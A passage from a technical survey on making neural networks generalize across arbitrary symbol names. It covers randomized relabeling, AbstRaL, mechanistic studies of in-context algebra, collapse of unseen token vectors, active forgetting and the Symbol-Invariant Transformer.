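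Randomized episodes don't have to make up all the training data. When they were mixed with ordinary instruction data, a share of about 16% was enough to get most of the gain on arbitrary labels, although models kept getting better at following flipped labels as the share rose. Lake and Baroni left 5% of their SCAN and COGS episodes unscrambled because, if every meaning is equally likely, the network has no initial hint about which input word goes with which action, which can slow training.

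Training for too long can make a model worse. Most of the change from symbol tuning came within 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and the 540B model got worse in all four settings after the first 1,000. In the deeper models that He and colleagues trained, the ability to solve new tasks appeared and then faded, so they had to stop training early. Testing on unfamiliar tasks during training would catch this decline, which accuracy on the training tasks might not show.

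The number of study examples per training episode should also vary. When Willkomm and colleagues tested transformers with five study examples, the one trained with five got 71% of new phrases right, and the one trained with 25 got 25%. Extra examples at test time could also hurt. A transformer trained with 15 examples got 88% right when given 25 and 41% when given 40.

Lake and Baroni also used each study phrase as an additional query, which the network could answer by copying. When Willkomm and colleagues removed these queries, accuracy on new phrases fell from 95% to 69%. Practice at finding the right example apparently helps a network learn to generalize from it.

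### Writing the abstraction down

An engineer can train a model to write out the structure of a problem explicitly, instead of relying on random variation to discourage memorizing. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) does this for grade-school math problems. To find Jung's age when Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older, the method replaces the numbers with symbols such as "in0" and "in1". The model then reasons in words and symbols until it reaches "in0 + in1". Ordinary software extracts the formula, puts the numbers back and calculates 14. Every problem of this form leads to the same formula, whatever its numbers are.

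Gao and colleagues made training data by having a larger language model rewrite existing solutions in this style. They kept only the rewritten solutions whose formulas gave the right answer. They first trained models to imitate these solutions, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. One reward depended on the final answer, and the other on how closely the formula matched the reference, symbol by symbol.

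The AbstRaL paper tests the models on GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers over 50 rounds. It also uses GSM-Plus, a benchmark that adds irrelevant information to problems. The table compares two Qwen2.5 models under prompting with eight worked examples, reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions, and AbstRaL.

| Model | Method | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant information added |
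|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Prompting | 38.0% | 34.0% | 22.7% |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 35.0% | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| | AbstRaL | 44.0% | 44.6% | 36.5% |
| 7B, math version | Prompting | 95.0% | 87.7% | 76.3% |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.0% | 88.1% | 81.5% |
| | AbstRaL | 91.0% | 90.2% | 82.3% |

AbstRaL almost removed the drop in performance from changing names and numbers. For the larger model, this was partly because AbstRaL did worse on the original problems, where Gao and colleagues suggest the other methods may benefit from problems that leaked into the model's earlier training. On the changed problems, AbstRaL beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only 2.1 points with this model. The smaller model improved much more, and on every test.

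The software is not the main cause of the gain. When the small model did the extraction and calculation itself, its accuracy on changed problems fell only from 44.6% to 43.6%. Without reinforcement learning, accuracy was 29.6%, which is worse than prompting. It dropped further, to 23.1%, when the model had to write the formula without reasoning in words first.

Gao and colleagues argue that augmentation would need a large amount of synthetic data to have a similar effect, but they trained none of their comparison models on renamed copies of the problems. Their method also requires a notation for the structure and a reference formula for every training problem. Arithmetic has both, but nobody can write a formula for what makes a review positive. For a task like that, the engineer can still redraw the labels, which requires only examples sorted into classes.

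## What networks learn when names have no fixed meaning

A network can answer correctly under new names without using the relations that make its answers right. Accuracy scores can't show whether it uses them, so researchers have examined the inner workings of small networks trained on data where names change meaning from one sequence to the next.

### Algebra with changing letters

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study, gives a network facts about how the elements of an unknown group combine and has it predict further facts. This group is separate from the group of relabelings. Cyclic groups work like clock arithmetic. With five elements, 2 + 4 = 1, because counting starts again at 0 after 4. Dihedral groups consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, and changing the order of two of these can change the result.

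For each sequence, a program picks one or more groups and randomly assigns their elements to 16 letters. It then writes 200 facts such as "kf=d", which means k combined with f gives d. In the next sequence, the same letters stand for other elements. Training covered 11 groups: the cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements and the dihedral groups of the triangle, square and pentagon. The main network was a four-layer transformer.

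In a sequence of 200 facts, the network can answer about 90% of questions without algebra, by copying an earlier fact. Todd and colleagues therefore tested it on questions where neither the fact nor its reversed form appeared anywhere else in the sequence. Accuracy on these questions stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The network was also nearly perfect on the three eight-element groups left out of training. This suggests that it wasn't simply memorizing the tables of the 11 training groups, working out which letter stands for which element, and looking up the answer, because none of those tables would fit a new group.

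The researchers also tried structures that have only some of a group's properties:

- In a quasigroup, every element appears exactly once in each row and column of the table, as in a sudoku without boxes. Accuracy on unseen facts never passed 50%. On the questions that this property alone can answer, it reached 100% with about 50 facts.
- In a magma, the table can be anything, and accuracy was near zero. No rule connects the entries, so no method could reliably infer a missing one.
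- In a semigroup, the only guaranteed rule is associativity, which means that (xy)z always equals x(yz). Accuracy was nearly perfect with enough facts.

The semigroup result is puzzling because associativity was the network's weakest rule. The test semigroup may have had other regularities the network could use.

### Five ways to find an answer

To find out which rules the network had learned, Todd and colleagues built five sets of test sequences, each containing the facts needed to apply one rule. The examples below use clock arithmetic with five elements, though the network sees only letters. The question is 2 + 4, except in the identity row, where it is 0 + 4.

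| Rule | Facts that give the answer | Accuracy with 5 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2+4=1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed copying | 4+2=1 | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity | 0+3=3, so adding 0 changes nothing | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 2+0=2, 2+1=3, 2+2=4 and 2+3=0, which leaves only 1 | 57% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | 1+3=4, 2+1=3 and 3+3=1, so 2+4 = 2+(1+3) = (2+1)+3 = 1 | 65% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |

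Every group obeys associativity, but the network used it least reliably and did worse as sequences got longer. Networks of other sizes that otherwise learned the task scored between about 52% and 88% on associativity.

The network could still do well overall because other rules cover most questions. When copying was impossible, the identity rule was enough to answer 28.7% of questions, averaged over sequence lengths. Cancellation covered another 39.1%, and associativity another 16.9%. Longer sequences also rule out more wrong answers, so cancellation more often leaves only one possible answer.

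### A copying head that ignores order

An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier positions to the current one. To find the heads responsible for copying, Todd and colleagues recorded each head's output on a sequence where copying worked and inserted it into a run where copying was impossible. One head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. It was also the main head for reversed facts, with an effect of 0.48.

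This head copies the answer from an earlier fact with the same two letters, making that answer more likely. If only the reversed fact appears, the head copies that fact's answer instead. Copying the reversed fact's answer always works in cyclic groups, where order doesn't matter. In dihedral groups, the head's top choice was right for only 32.5% of questions with a reversed fact, although 97% of the time it was the letter the head attended to most. Copying the reversed fact's answer would be right for 57% of pairs of different elements in the square's symmetry group, 40% in the triangle's, and 33% in the pentagon's.

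The head has therefore learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on names, since a reversed fact is a surface cue that is just as useful however the letters are renamed. Training rewarded this shortcut. Averaged over sequence lengths, plain copying could answer 67.9% of training questions, and a reversed fact was available for another 12.1%.

Other parts of the network may correct this head, however. The whole network correctly answered 98% to 100% of the questions with reversed facts in sequences of 50 facts or more. Todd and colleagues do not separately report the network's accuracy on pairs whose order matters, so it is unclear how often the shortcut causes a wrong answer.

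The other two mechanisms are closer to structural solutions. For identity questions, one head promotes both letters in the question. The copying head then suppresses the letter that earlier facts show to be the identity, which leaves the other letter as the answer. When the researchers shifted the network's activations in the direction that marks identity questions, it answered with one of the question's own letters 99.2% of the time, although none of the questions involved an identity. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the network chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time. When the false fact made the right-hand letter look like the identity, it chose the left-hand letter 79.6% of the time.

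To answer by cancellation, the network promotes all the letters in the question's group, then suppresses those that can't be the answer. If k combined with f gives d, then k combined with any other letter can't also give d. One head mainly suppresses the answers from facts that share the question's left letter, and another does the same for the right letter. Transferring the set of possible letters from one sequence to another changed the network's answer as predicted 99.8% of the time.

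The network treated the letters almost interchangeably, but perhaps not completely. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from the network's activations whether a given letter had been ruled out. The probe for "a" was right 77% of the time, compared with 81% to 87% for the other letters. The researchers suggest that this gap may exist because "a" never stood for an identity element in training.

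Networks also learned the rules in a consistent order. They first learned which letters belong together, then copying, then reversed copying. Identity and cancellation came next, developing together, and associativity came last. Putting more groups into each sequence made copying less useful, and networks trained this way solved new questions sooner and more accurately. An engineer can therefore weaken a shortcut that survives relabeling by changing which facts appear together.

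### Memorization weakens the training signal

In the algebra task, the letters had no fixed meanings to memorize. In most data, some names do keep their meanings, and memorizing them competes with learning to use the context. Musat and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for the recall task, where the network must output the token that was paired with the sequence's last token.

The network can do this with either of two circuits, which are sets of weights that together perform one operation. In the in-context circuit, the first attention layer records which token came before each token, the second finds the earlier occurrence of the query, and the output layer copies the token that followed it. The memorized circuit needs only a stored map from each token to its usual partner, so the network learns it first.

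The researchers confirmed these roles by deleting parts of a trained network. With only the three in-context parts left, it answered 75% of in-context questions correctly, close to the full network's 77%. Removing any one of those three as well lowered this to at most 5%. With only the stored map left, the network answered 99% of questions about memorized pairs correctly, but 1% of in-context questions.

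Two properties of the data determine how much the circuits compete:

- f_r is the share of tokens that are rare. The theory treats a rare token as one the network never sees twice, so it can't memorize a partner for it.
- f_v is the share of questions about common tokens where the right partner is not the usual one. In a computer science text, for example, "Turing" usually follows "Alan", but sometimes another surname does.

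Once the stored map is in place, it correctly answers a fraction (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v) of the questions. The loss on those questions is close to zero, so they no longer change the weights much. The in-context circuit can learn only from the rest:

gradient with memorization ≈ (f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v) × gradient without memorization.

If f_r and f_v are both 0.1, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the in-context circuit gets about a fifth of the training signal it would otherwise get. As f_v approaches 1, so does the factor, regardless of f_r. If f_r and f_v are both zero, almost no signal is left.

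The theorem assumes that the stored map already gives its answers with near certainty, that the vocabulary is very large, and that the query's usual partner never appears in an unrelated pair in the same sequence. The last assumption can easily fail when there are few common tokens, even if many rare ones are added. The proof covers a simplified transformer and gradients averaged over all the data. It gives the size of the gradient, not the length of training. Many common optimizers rescale gradients, so the actual delay may be shorter than the factor suggests.

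A second theorem is that the in-context gradient is proportional to burstiness, b, the number of times the relevant pair appears in the context. Each copy adds the same signal, while the signals from unrelated pairs cancel out on average. The proportionality holds when unrelated pairs greatly outnumber the copies, so it is at best a rough guide for the sequences of Chan and colleagues, where the queried character could take up three of the eight examples.

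The theory also suggests that full relabeling would keep memorization from weakening the in-context circuit. Rare tokens in this model get new random vectors in every sequence, much as relabeled names get new meanings. If every token is treated this way, f_r and the factor are both 1. Relabeling half the sequences would preserve at least half of the signal. These predictions are inferences, because the theorem starts with a network that has already memorized usual partners, which full relabeling would prevent. The theorem also doesn't establish whether in-context ability lasts once a network has it.

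### Deciphering renamed text

A network can still memorize the patterns behind names when the names change. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on ordinary text, giving each token a random vector that stays the same within a sequence but changes in the next, so no token has a fixed meaning. To the model, "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are the same text because each is a consistent renaming of the other.

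A person who knows English can solve a puzzle like this by working out which symbol stands for which letter. The ideal model does the same. If π is a possible renaming, its prediction is

p′(next | text) = Σ_π P(π | text) × p(π⁻¹(next) | π⁻¹(text)).

The predictor with the lowest expected loss on randomly renamed English averages over the possible renamings. For each one, it undoes the renaming, makes an ordinary English prediction, and weights that prediction by the renaming's probability given the text so far. Full relabeling therefore rewards the model for storing knowledge of English, as long as it can recover the renaming from the context.

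Huang and colleagues prove that, as the text gets longer, this ideal model's predictions approach, on average, those of a model given the true names. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the gap shrinks as (d/T)^(1/4), where d is the number of different tokens and T is the length of the text, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much text.

The trained models had 150 million parameters. One version read text as single characters, from a set of about 130. After 511 characters, it had a perplexity of 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. Early in the text, the gap between the two models was nine times the ordinary model's perplexity. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap shrank much more slowly, since few tokens appear more than once in such a short text. The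 gap shrank faster on computer code than on Wikipedia articles.

To test whether the character model had deciphered the text, the researchers trained a probe to identify the original letters from the model's activations. They then gave the model English in which every lowercase letter had been replaced by another character. Across 1,000 texts, the cipher key recovered from the probe's answers had an average precision of 99.6% by the end of the text.

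Another test used a short story about a man who loses his "zat", with "b" replaced by "z". At first, the probe gave some probability to b, h, c and m. When the story described the zat flying "zackward", the probe settled on b. Only knowledge of English words can rule out the other letters. The model might not use all the information that a probe finds in its activations, but its low perplexity suggests that it uses much of what it has deciphered.

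Relabeling alone therefore does not prevent a network from using memorized content. It keeps the network from permanently attaching that content to a name, but the network can still attach it to a role it identifies from context. Similarly, with the anonymized news stories of Hermann and colleagues, a model that had memorized enough about public figures could work out from a story who "ent212" is and then answer from memory.

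The models learned to handle arbitrary symbols even though they also stored knowledge of English. When the task was to look up a symbol's partner in a list, the character model trained on mixed text got 91.8% right, compared with 48.5% for an ordinary model. When the task was to rearrange symbols in the same way as the examples, it got 59.4% right, compared with 27.7%.

Huang and colleagues consider full relabeling too extreme for most practical uses, because the context would have to make every word's meaning clear. They also tried giving random vectors to only about 20% of the tokens in each sequence. The partial version was 25% more likely to help than to hurt on a broad collection of language tasks.

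### Stored rankings and step-by-step inference

The same network can hold memorized content and reason in context. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, using transitive inference, which means inferring "A is larger than C" from "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C". In what they call the geometric strategy, the learner stores the items in order along an internal scale and compares their positions. In the algebraic strategy, it links the statements in the context one by one.

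The geometric strategy should be more accurate for items that are far apart on the stored scale, because they are easier to distinguish. The algebraic strategy should be less accurate for these items, because it has to link more statements to compare them. Researchers can therefore tell from a learner's answers alone which strategy it is using.

Small transformers were trained first on many orderings and then on one fixed ordering of seven items. Their accuracy rose with the distance between items in the familiar ordering, but fell with distance for new items whose order they had to read from the context. Forty people showed the same reversal, and so did 15 of 18 large language models. The small transformers had learned from worked examples to write out reasoning steps, so their results don't show that the algebraic strategy develops unaided. The language models had no special training for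 the task.

When the context contradicted a stored ordering, the small transformers mostly followed the stored one if they had to answer at once, but increasingly followed the context if they could reason first. Language models behaved similarly, with a longer reasoning budget improving accuracy on reversed orderings in 98 of 110 combinations of a model and a type of fact, such as the populations of countries.

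The strategies also depend on different parts of the network. When Russin and colleagues erased the direction in the activations that encodes rank, the small transformers got much worse at the familiar ordering but could still reason from the context. Disabling the two attention heads that attended most to the context had the opposite effect. The same two interventions also separated the strategies in Qwen3-32B, a large language model in which they disabled 32 of 4,096 heads.

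These parts can still compete during training. When the researchers disabled the context-reading heads while a network was learning a fixed ordering, the network later did better on unpracticed pairs from that ordering but worse on new orderings. Reasoning from the context had apparently left the network less to memorize, the reverse of Musat and colleagues' finding that a memorized answer leaves less for the in-context circuit to learn.

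The mix of training data determines which strategy a network learns. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 orderings of the same items and gave the m-th ordering a probability proportional to m^(−α). When α was 0, all the orderings were equally common, and the networks were best at reading new orderings from the context. When α was 10, one ordering made up almost all the data, and the networks mostly relied on memory. When α was between 2 and 4, they did well at both. The most common ordering then made up about 61% to 92% of the training data, so a fairly small share of other orderings was enough to keep the networks reading new orderings from the context.

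Reordering the same items is similar to relabeling them, since each item takes another's place in the ranking. But these networks saw only 100 orderings, each with its own cue, so they could also memorize which ordering went with which cue. When names are redrawn at random in every sequence, no cue identifies the new assignment.

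## Making the learned rule work on symbols never seen in training

Redrawing names in every episode keeps a network from tying an answer to a name, but the names still come from one set used throughout training. A held-out symbol is a harder test because the network has learned nothing about it. Training can even make the network worse at handling such symbols than it was early on.

### Why some networks cannot tell YY from YZ

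Most people who are told that AA, GG and MM are good words and AG and LM are bad ones will say that YY is good and YZ is bad. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, prove that many learning algorithms cannot reach this conclusion.

Let L(D, w) be the rating that an algorithm gives to the word w after training on the data D, and let τ be a transformation of words. The proof needs two conditions:

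1. The transformation leaves the training data unchanged, so τ(D) = D.
2. Transforming the training data and the test word together leaves the rating unchanged, so L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

It then takes one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The first step uses condition 1 and the second uses condition 2. The algorithm must therefore give w and τ(w) the same rating.

For the identity task, let τ swap Y and Z in the second position only. No training word contains either letter, so the training data stays the same, but YY becomes YZ. An algorithm that meets condition 2 rates both words the same, so it gets at least one of them wrong. It fails because it has a symmetry that the task lacks. This τ is not a relabeling, because it renames letters only in the second position. A consistent swap would turn YY into ZZ, which should get the same rating as YY.

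Condition 2 depends on how the letters are encoded. In a one-hot encoding, each letter has its own input unit in each position. The weights for Y and Z in the second position start as random draws from the same distribution, and training can't make them differ systematically, for the reason Marcus gave about unused input units. One network may rate YY above YZ by chance, but over many random starts the two words get the same distribution of ratings.

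The argument also covers letters encoded as vectors at right angles to each other, even if every vector uses all the input units. A network can therefore fail on a new symbol even when the symbol activates only units that training has already adjusted. For the rule to carry over, the symbol's vector must also overlap with the vectors of familiar symbols. In experiments with 24 doubles and 48 mixed pairs, fully connected networks showed no sign of the rule with either of these encodings. They partly succeeded with a third encoding, in which each letter switched on three of 26 units and letters could share units, rating YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY.

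Overlap probably also explains the better results of Tong and Pehlevan, whose symbols were random vectors. Such vectors overlap slightly, which may be enough when the trained weights are much larger than the initial ones. Their approximate theory predicts about 97% accuracy on new symbols after training on only five symbols. For networks whose internal representations barely change, their upper bound on the number of training symbols needed grows with the square of the vectors' dimension.

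The argument also doesn't apply to a network that uses the same weights for both positions. YY then produces the same internal vector twice, while YZ produces two different vectors, and the network can compare them. Brugiapaglia and colleagues state a version of their theorem for recurrent networks, which do share weights, but the proof wrongly assumes that the pair of vectors for YY has the same distribution as the pair for YZ. An untrained network that outputs the distance between its two vectors is a counterexample, since it gives zero for YY and a positive number for YZ. Their recurrent networks did fail with the first two encodings, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

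### Template tasks and a guarantee for transformers

Boix-Adserà and colleagues extend the same/different task to a large family of template tasks. A template is a string that contains wildcards, written here as Greek letters. Replacing each wildcard with a different token that is not already in the template gives an example. The template ααβST matches QQRST but not QQQST, because α and β must stand for different tokens.

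In one task, the examples are short programs whose variable names don't affect the answer. All examples of a template have the same label. The template "α=1; β=−1; print(α)" has the label +1, and "α=1; β=−1; print(β)" has the label −1. Training uses one set of names and the test uses another.

For a transformer trained on n examples, the error on any string that matches a template is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

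with a probability of at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where C and c are constants that depend on the task and the network. The quantity ρ measures how varied the names in the training data are:

ρ = the minimum, over templates and tokens, of 1 / P(the token fills one of the template's wildcards).

If a program fills two wildcards at random from 100 tokens, each token has a 2-in-100 chance of being chosen, so ρ is 50. With 400 tokens, ρ is 200 and the second term halves. Adding examples that use the same 100 tokens reduces only the first term, so the bound can approach zero only if the pool of tokens grows too.

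The theorem covers a very wide one-layer transformer in which training changes only the final weights. It predicts a string's label from how similar the string is to the training strings. In a comparable fully connected network, similarity depends only on how many positions hold the same token in both strings. CC shares no tokens with AA or AB, so it is equally dissimilar to both. A transformer also compares positions within each string. The two tokens match in CC and AA but not in AB, so CC is more similar to strings like AA.

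Boix-Adserà and colleagues used this to make transformers learn from less data. They gave each attention head one trainable number that directly raises the attention between positions holding the same token. On several template tasks, this cut the data needed by about a factor of ten.

Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extend the theory to classification with the logistic loss and show that ρ doesn't capture the pattern of collisions between training examples. A collision occurs when two examples happen to share a name, and it disturbs learning. When each example draws two names from 100, two examples collide about 4% of the time. In the same/different task, two doubles collide only 1% of the time, a double and a mixed pair 2%, and two mixed pairs about 4%, but ρ is a single number, 50, for the whole task. Two datasets can have the same ρ and use every name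 equally often, yet differ in which examples collide and in how well a model generalizes. A large number of names is therefore less useful if the same few combinations keep recurring.

### Copying a symbol the network has never produced

Choosing between two fixed labels is easier than producing a new symbol. In the simplest copying task, the training data contains A → A, B → B and C → C, and the test is D → D.

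Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyze a network with only an attention layer. Each token x has a vector v_x, which the network uses both to read the token and to score it as an output. For a one-token input, the score of output y is roughly

v_y · M v_x,

where M is a matrix of trained weights. Early in training, learning to copy A adds a multiple of v_A v_Aᵀ to M. This changes the score of D, when the input is D, by an amount proportional to (v_D · v_A)². In a high-dimensional space, random vectors are almost at right angles, so the change is close to zero. Learning to copy A, B and C does almost nothing for D, and the problem gets worse as the vectors get longer.

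The remedy is to replace M with M + bI, where I is the identity matrix and b is one trainable number per head. The score of D now includes b(v_D · v_D). Every copied training token pushes b up, and a higher b helps with every token, including unseen ones. The proof covers only the start of training on this one task. In a test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters, adding both a and b to each head required 288 more. Perplexity fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small set of Wikipedia articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger set.

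The remedy also requires different tokens to have clearly different vectors. If the input is D and v_D is nearly the same as v_E, the outputs D and E get nearly the same score for any reasonable value of b.

### The vectors of unseen tokens collapse

*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) shows that training tends to cause this problem. A language model's vocabulary can include tokens that never occur in its training data. Training still changes their vectors, because the model learns to give those tokens low scores, and the vectors end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

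Suppose that tokens i and j never occur as answers, and let W_i and W_j be their output vectors. After one step of gradient descent,

new distance between W_i and W_j ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance.

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, r is the greatest possible length of the network's final activations, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either token on any training example. The distance must shrink whenever r²p is less than λ. Modern networks usually normalize their final activations, which keeps r fixed, and p approaches zero as the network fits its data.

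The lemma gives only an upper limit, and it doesn't strictly apply to the networks Lazić and colleagues trained, because they used AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales gradients. Weight decay is probably not the main reason the vectors collapsed. In the main experiments, λ was 0.001, the learning rate was at most 0.0001, and training lasted 50,000 steps, so weight decay alone would have brought two vectors only about 0.5% closer. The vectors also collapsed in a run without weight decay. A likelier cause is the training signal that lowers the scores of unseen tokens. It pushes all their vectors in similar directions, and it pushes hardest on whichever token scores higher, which evens out the scores.

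The experiments used logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?", with up to 20 symbols and 40 rules. A ten-layer transformer had to write out each step of reasoning before answering, so it had to copy symbols repeatedly. The training problems used symbols from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600, and another 100 tokens were kept for testing.

All the models did well on familiar symbols, but the standard transformer failed when even one symbol was new. It left the new symbol out of its reasoning or wrote a familiar one instead, and it mostly erred by answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

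Lazić and colleagues then added copy attention, a variant of the bI remedy in which a set of heads sends the vectors of input tokens straight to the output layer. With it, models trained on 600 or more symbols could handle one new symbol early in training, but only the one trained on 9,600 could still do so later. When every symbol in a problem was new, copy attention failed at all four sizes. New symbols have nearly the same vector, so several of them are hard to tell apart, while a single one is easy to tell from familiar symbols.

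Freezing the token vectors at their random starting values also prevents the collapse, as does resetting them to new random values every 100 steps. The table shows the results when all the symbols in a problem were new.

| Token vectors | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Failed | Failed |
| Frozen | Worked | Worked better, or with fewer training symbols |
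| Reset throughout training | Worked with enough training symbols | Worked |
| Reset for the first 10,000 steps only | Failed once the resets stopped | Worked, except with 150 training symbols |

The last result shows that collapse does not always cause failure. After the resets stopped, the vectors of the unseen tokens became very similar again, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. This measure is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The model with copy attention could still tell the tokens apart, perhaps because its attention had become sharp enough to pick up small differences.

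Freezing the vectors hurts ordinary language modeling, where they usually store useful information about words. Small transformers trained on web text had a considerably higher loss with frozen vectors, and copy attention lowered it slightly. Freezing or resetting only the vectors of the logic symbols worked worse than freezing or resetting all of them, and Lazić and colleagues could not explain why.

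### Unused and rare tokens in larger models

Google left 99 tokens unused in its Gemma 3 models so that other developers could give them a meaning. Lazić and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity among these tokens and among 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens.

| Gemma 3 model | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
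| 27B | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The collapse is much weaker in the larger models, which also have longer vectors. When the researchers fine-tuned the 1B model on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps if the symbols were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps if they were unused tokens. Learning may have been slower with unused tokens because their vectors are similar, or because the model had already seen adjectives and letters many times. Giving the unused tokens distinct random vectors before fine-tuning would separate the two explanations.

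Rare tokens can have a similar problem. *TIDE* (2026) compared pairs of poorly trained tokens in a LLaMA-type model with about a billion parameters. Swapping one token of a pair for the other in a sentence left the model's internal activations nearly identical in most layers.

Most new names in real text avoid the problem, because a language model splits an unfamiliar name into familiar tokens. Lazić and colleagues tested this with made-up names spelled from the 26 letters, one token per letter. Models handled new names well if the names were no longer than those in training, but did worse on names even one letter longer. Models trained on names of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer names short. Those trained on names of up to four or five letters had more trouble when two names began with the same letters. Engineers who randomize names should therefore vary the names' length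 and include names that look alike.

### An ability that appears early and fades

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) defines structural in-context learning as the ability to use context with arbitrary new tokens. The paper tests for this ability by replacing a token's vector with a random one. If the model can still do the task, its method does not depend on anything stored in the original vector.

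They first tested MultiBERTs, a set of published language models with copies saved at many points in training. In a sentence like "the gluck is wug", a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. The researchers put random vectors in those two places and trained probes to predict the part of speech from the model's activations. Accuracy rose sharply early in training and then fell to chance. The same happened in Pythia-1.4B, a larger model of a different type.

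Small transformers trained on an artificial version of the task also gained the ability and then lost it. Many could still use context with familiar tokens, so a test using only those tokens would have missed the loss. The practical harm was greatest when a few tokens made up most of the data. In that case the models failed on rare tokens, but their overall accuracy stayed high because those tokens seldom appeared.

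To preserve the ability, Anand and colleagues used active forgetting, which Yihong Chen and colleagues had introduced in 2023 to help language models adapt to new languages. The method resets all the token vectors to random values at a fixed interval, here every 1,000 steps. Information stored in the vectors is repeatedly erased, so the rest of the network has to learn a method that works without it. With resets throughout training, the small models became nearly perfect on random vectors. But they could no longer memorize anything about particular tokens, which they need to do when the context doesn't contain the answer.

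Anand and colleagues therefore stopped the resets partway through training. With these temporary resets, the models memorized common tokens and still used context for rare and new ones. The researchers had to search for a suitable reset interval and stopping point for each data distribution. Weight decay, which earlier work had used to preserve in-context learning with familiar tokens, did not preserve it with new ones.

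The method can also work on a model that has already been trained. During 2,000 steps of fine-tuning GPT-2, the researchers replaced about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random vectors and restored the original vectors after every step. GPT-2 became much better at completing syllogisms whose subject had a random vector. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text did not have this effect.

Resets must do more than prevent collapse, which is the explanation Lazić and colleagues suggest. When Anand and colleagues tested their models with fresh random vectors, which could not have collapsed, the normally trained ones still failed. The rest of the network had apparently learned to depend on information that training puts into the vectors of familiar tokens. So giving an unused token a fresh random vector after training would not be enough by itself.

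The two groups also got different results with temporary resets, which worked without copy attention for Anand and colleagues but not for Lazić and colleagues. Both tasks required the model to output new tokens, but the logic problems could contain 20 new symbols instead of two. The test tokens for the logic problems also stayed in the vocabulary after the resets stopped, so their vectors could collapse.

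### The Symbol-Invariant Transformer

Işık and Li build the symmetry into the network, so that no interchangeable token has a vector of its own. Their Symbol-Invariant Transformer processes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each interchangeable token. In a token's own stream, one learned vector marks that token and another marks every other interchangeable token. Fixed tokens keep their usual vectors. For the formula "p and not q", the streams are:

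| Stream | Input |
|---|---|
| p | THIS and not OTHER |
| q | OTHER and not THIS |

All streams use the same weights. A single stream cannot distinguish two "other" tokens, so the network also combines the streams. It averages their activations at each position, but where an interchangeable token occurs, it uses the activations from that token's own stream. The final score of each interchangeable token comes from its own stream, and the final score of each fixed token is the average over all streams.

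Renaming p and q changes only which stream belongs to which name. The shared weights do the same computation in every stream, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the network is exactly equivariant to every relabeling of the interchangeable tokens. Adding a new name requires a new stream but no new weights.

Işık and Li compared this network with two methods that don't guarantee the symmetry. One randomly renames the tokens during training. The other gives each interchangeable token a vector with a learned part that all of them share and a random part that distinguishes them. The models had to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula, or a sequence of events that satisfies a temporal logic formula, which describes what must hold over time.

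In one test, the names first appeared in the same order in every training answer, so the order became a surface cue. In another, the researchers cut the training data from 800,000 examples to 80,000. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Method | Logic, names in fixed order | Logic, less data | Temporal logic, names in fixed order | Temporal logic, less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41.57% | 63.26% | 34.13% | 87.47% |
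| Random renaming | 93.85% | 57.48% | 97.96% | 89.50% |
| Random vectors | 93.25% | 55.23% | 95.94% | 87.32% |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | 98.03% | 70.43% | 98.24% | 93.46% |

With the full dataset, random renaming removed almost all the harm from the misleading order. The built-in symmetry helped most when data was scarce. On the logic task, renaming did worse than ordinary training in that setting.

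The researchers also tested formulas with up to ten names after training with at most five. On the logic task, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer did much better than the other methods, including a standard transformer trained on data with ten names. On temporal logic, all the methods scored about the same, probably because the hard part there is reasoning about time, not relating the names to each other.

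More names require more computation and memory. For S names and an input of length L, attention takes on the order of S × L² operations, compared with L² in a standard transformer. At ten names, the network was still fast, averaging 5.13 milliseconds per logic problem, up from 3.38. Going from five names to ten doubled the memory needed on temporal logic, from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes. A program with hundreds of variables could take too much time or memory. The network also can't output a name that is missing from the input, because every interchangeable token in the output needs a stream and the streams come from the input. Işık and Li suggest reserving some streams for new names but did not test this.

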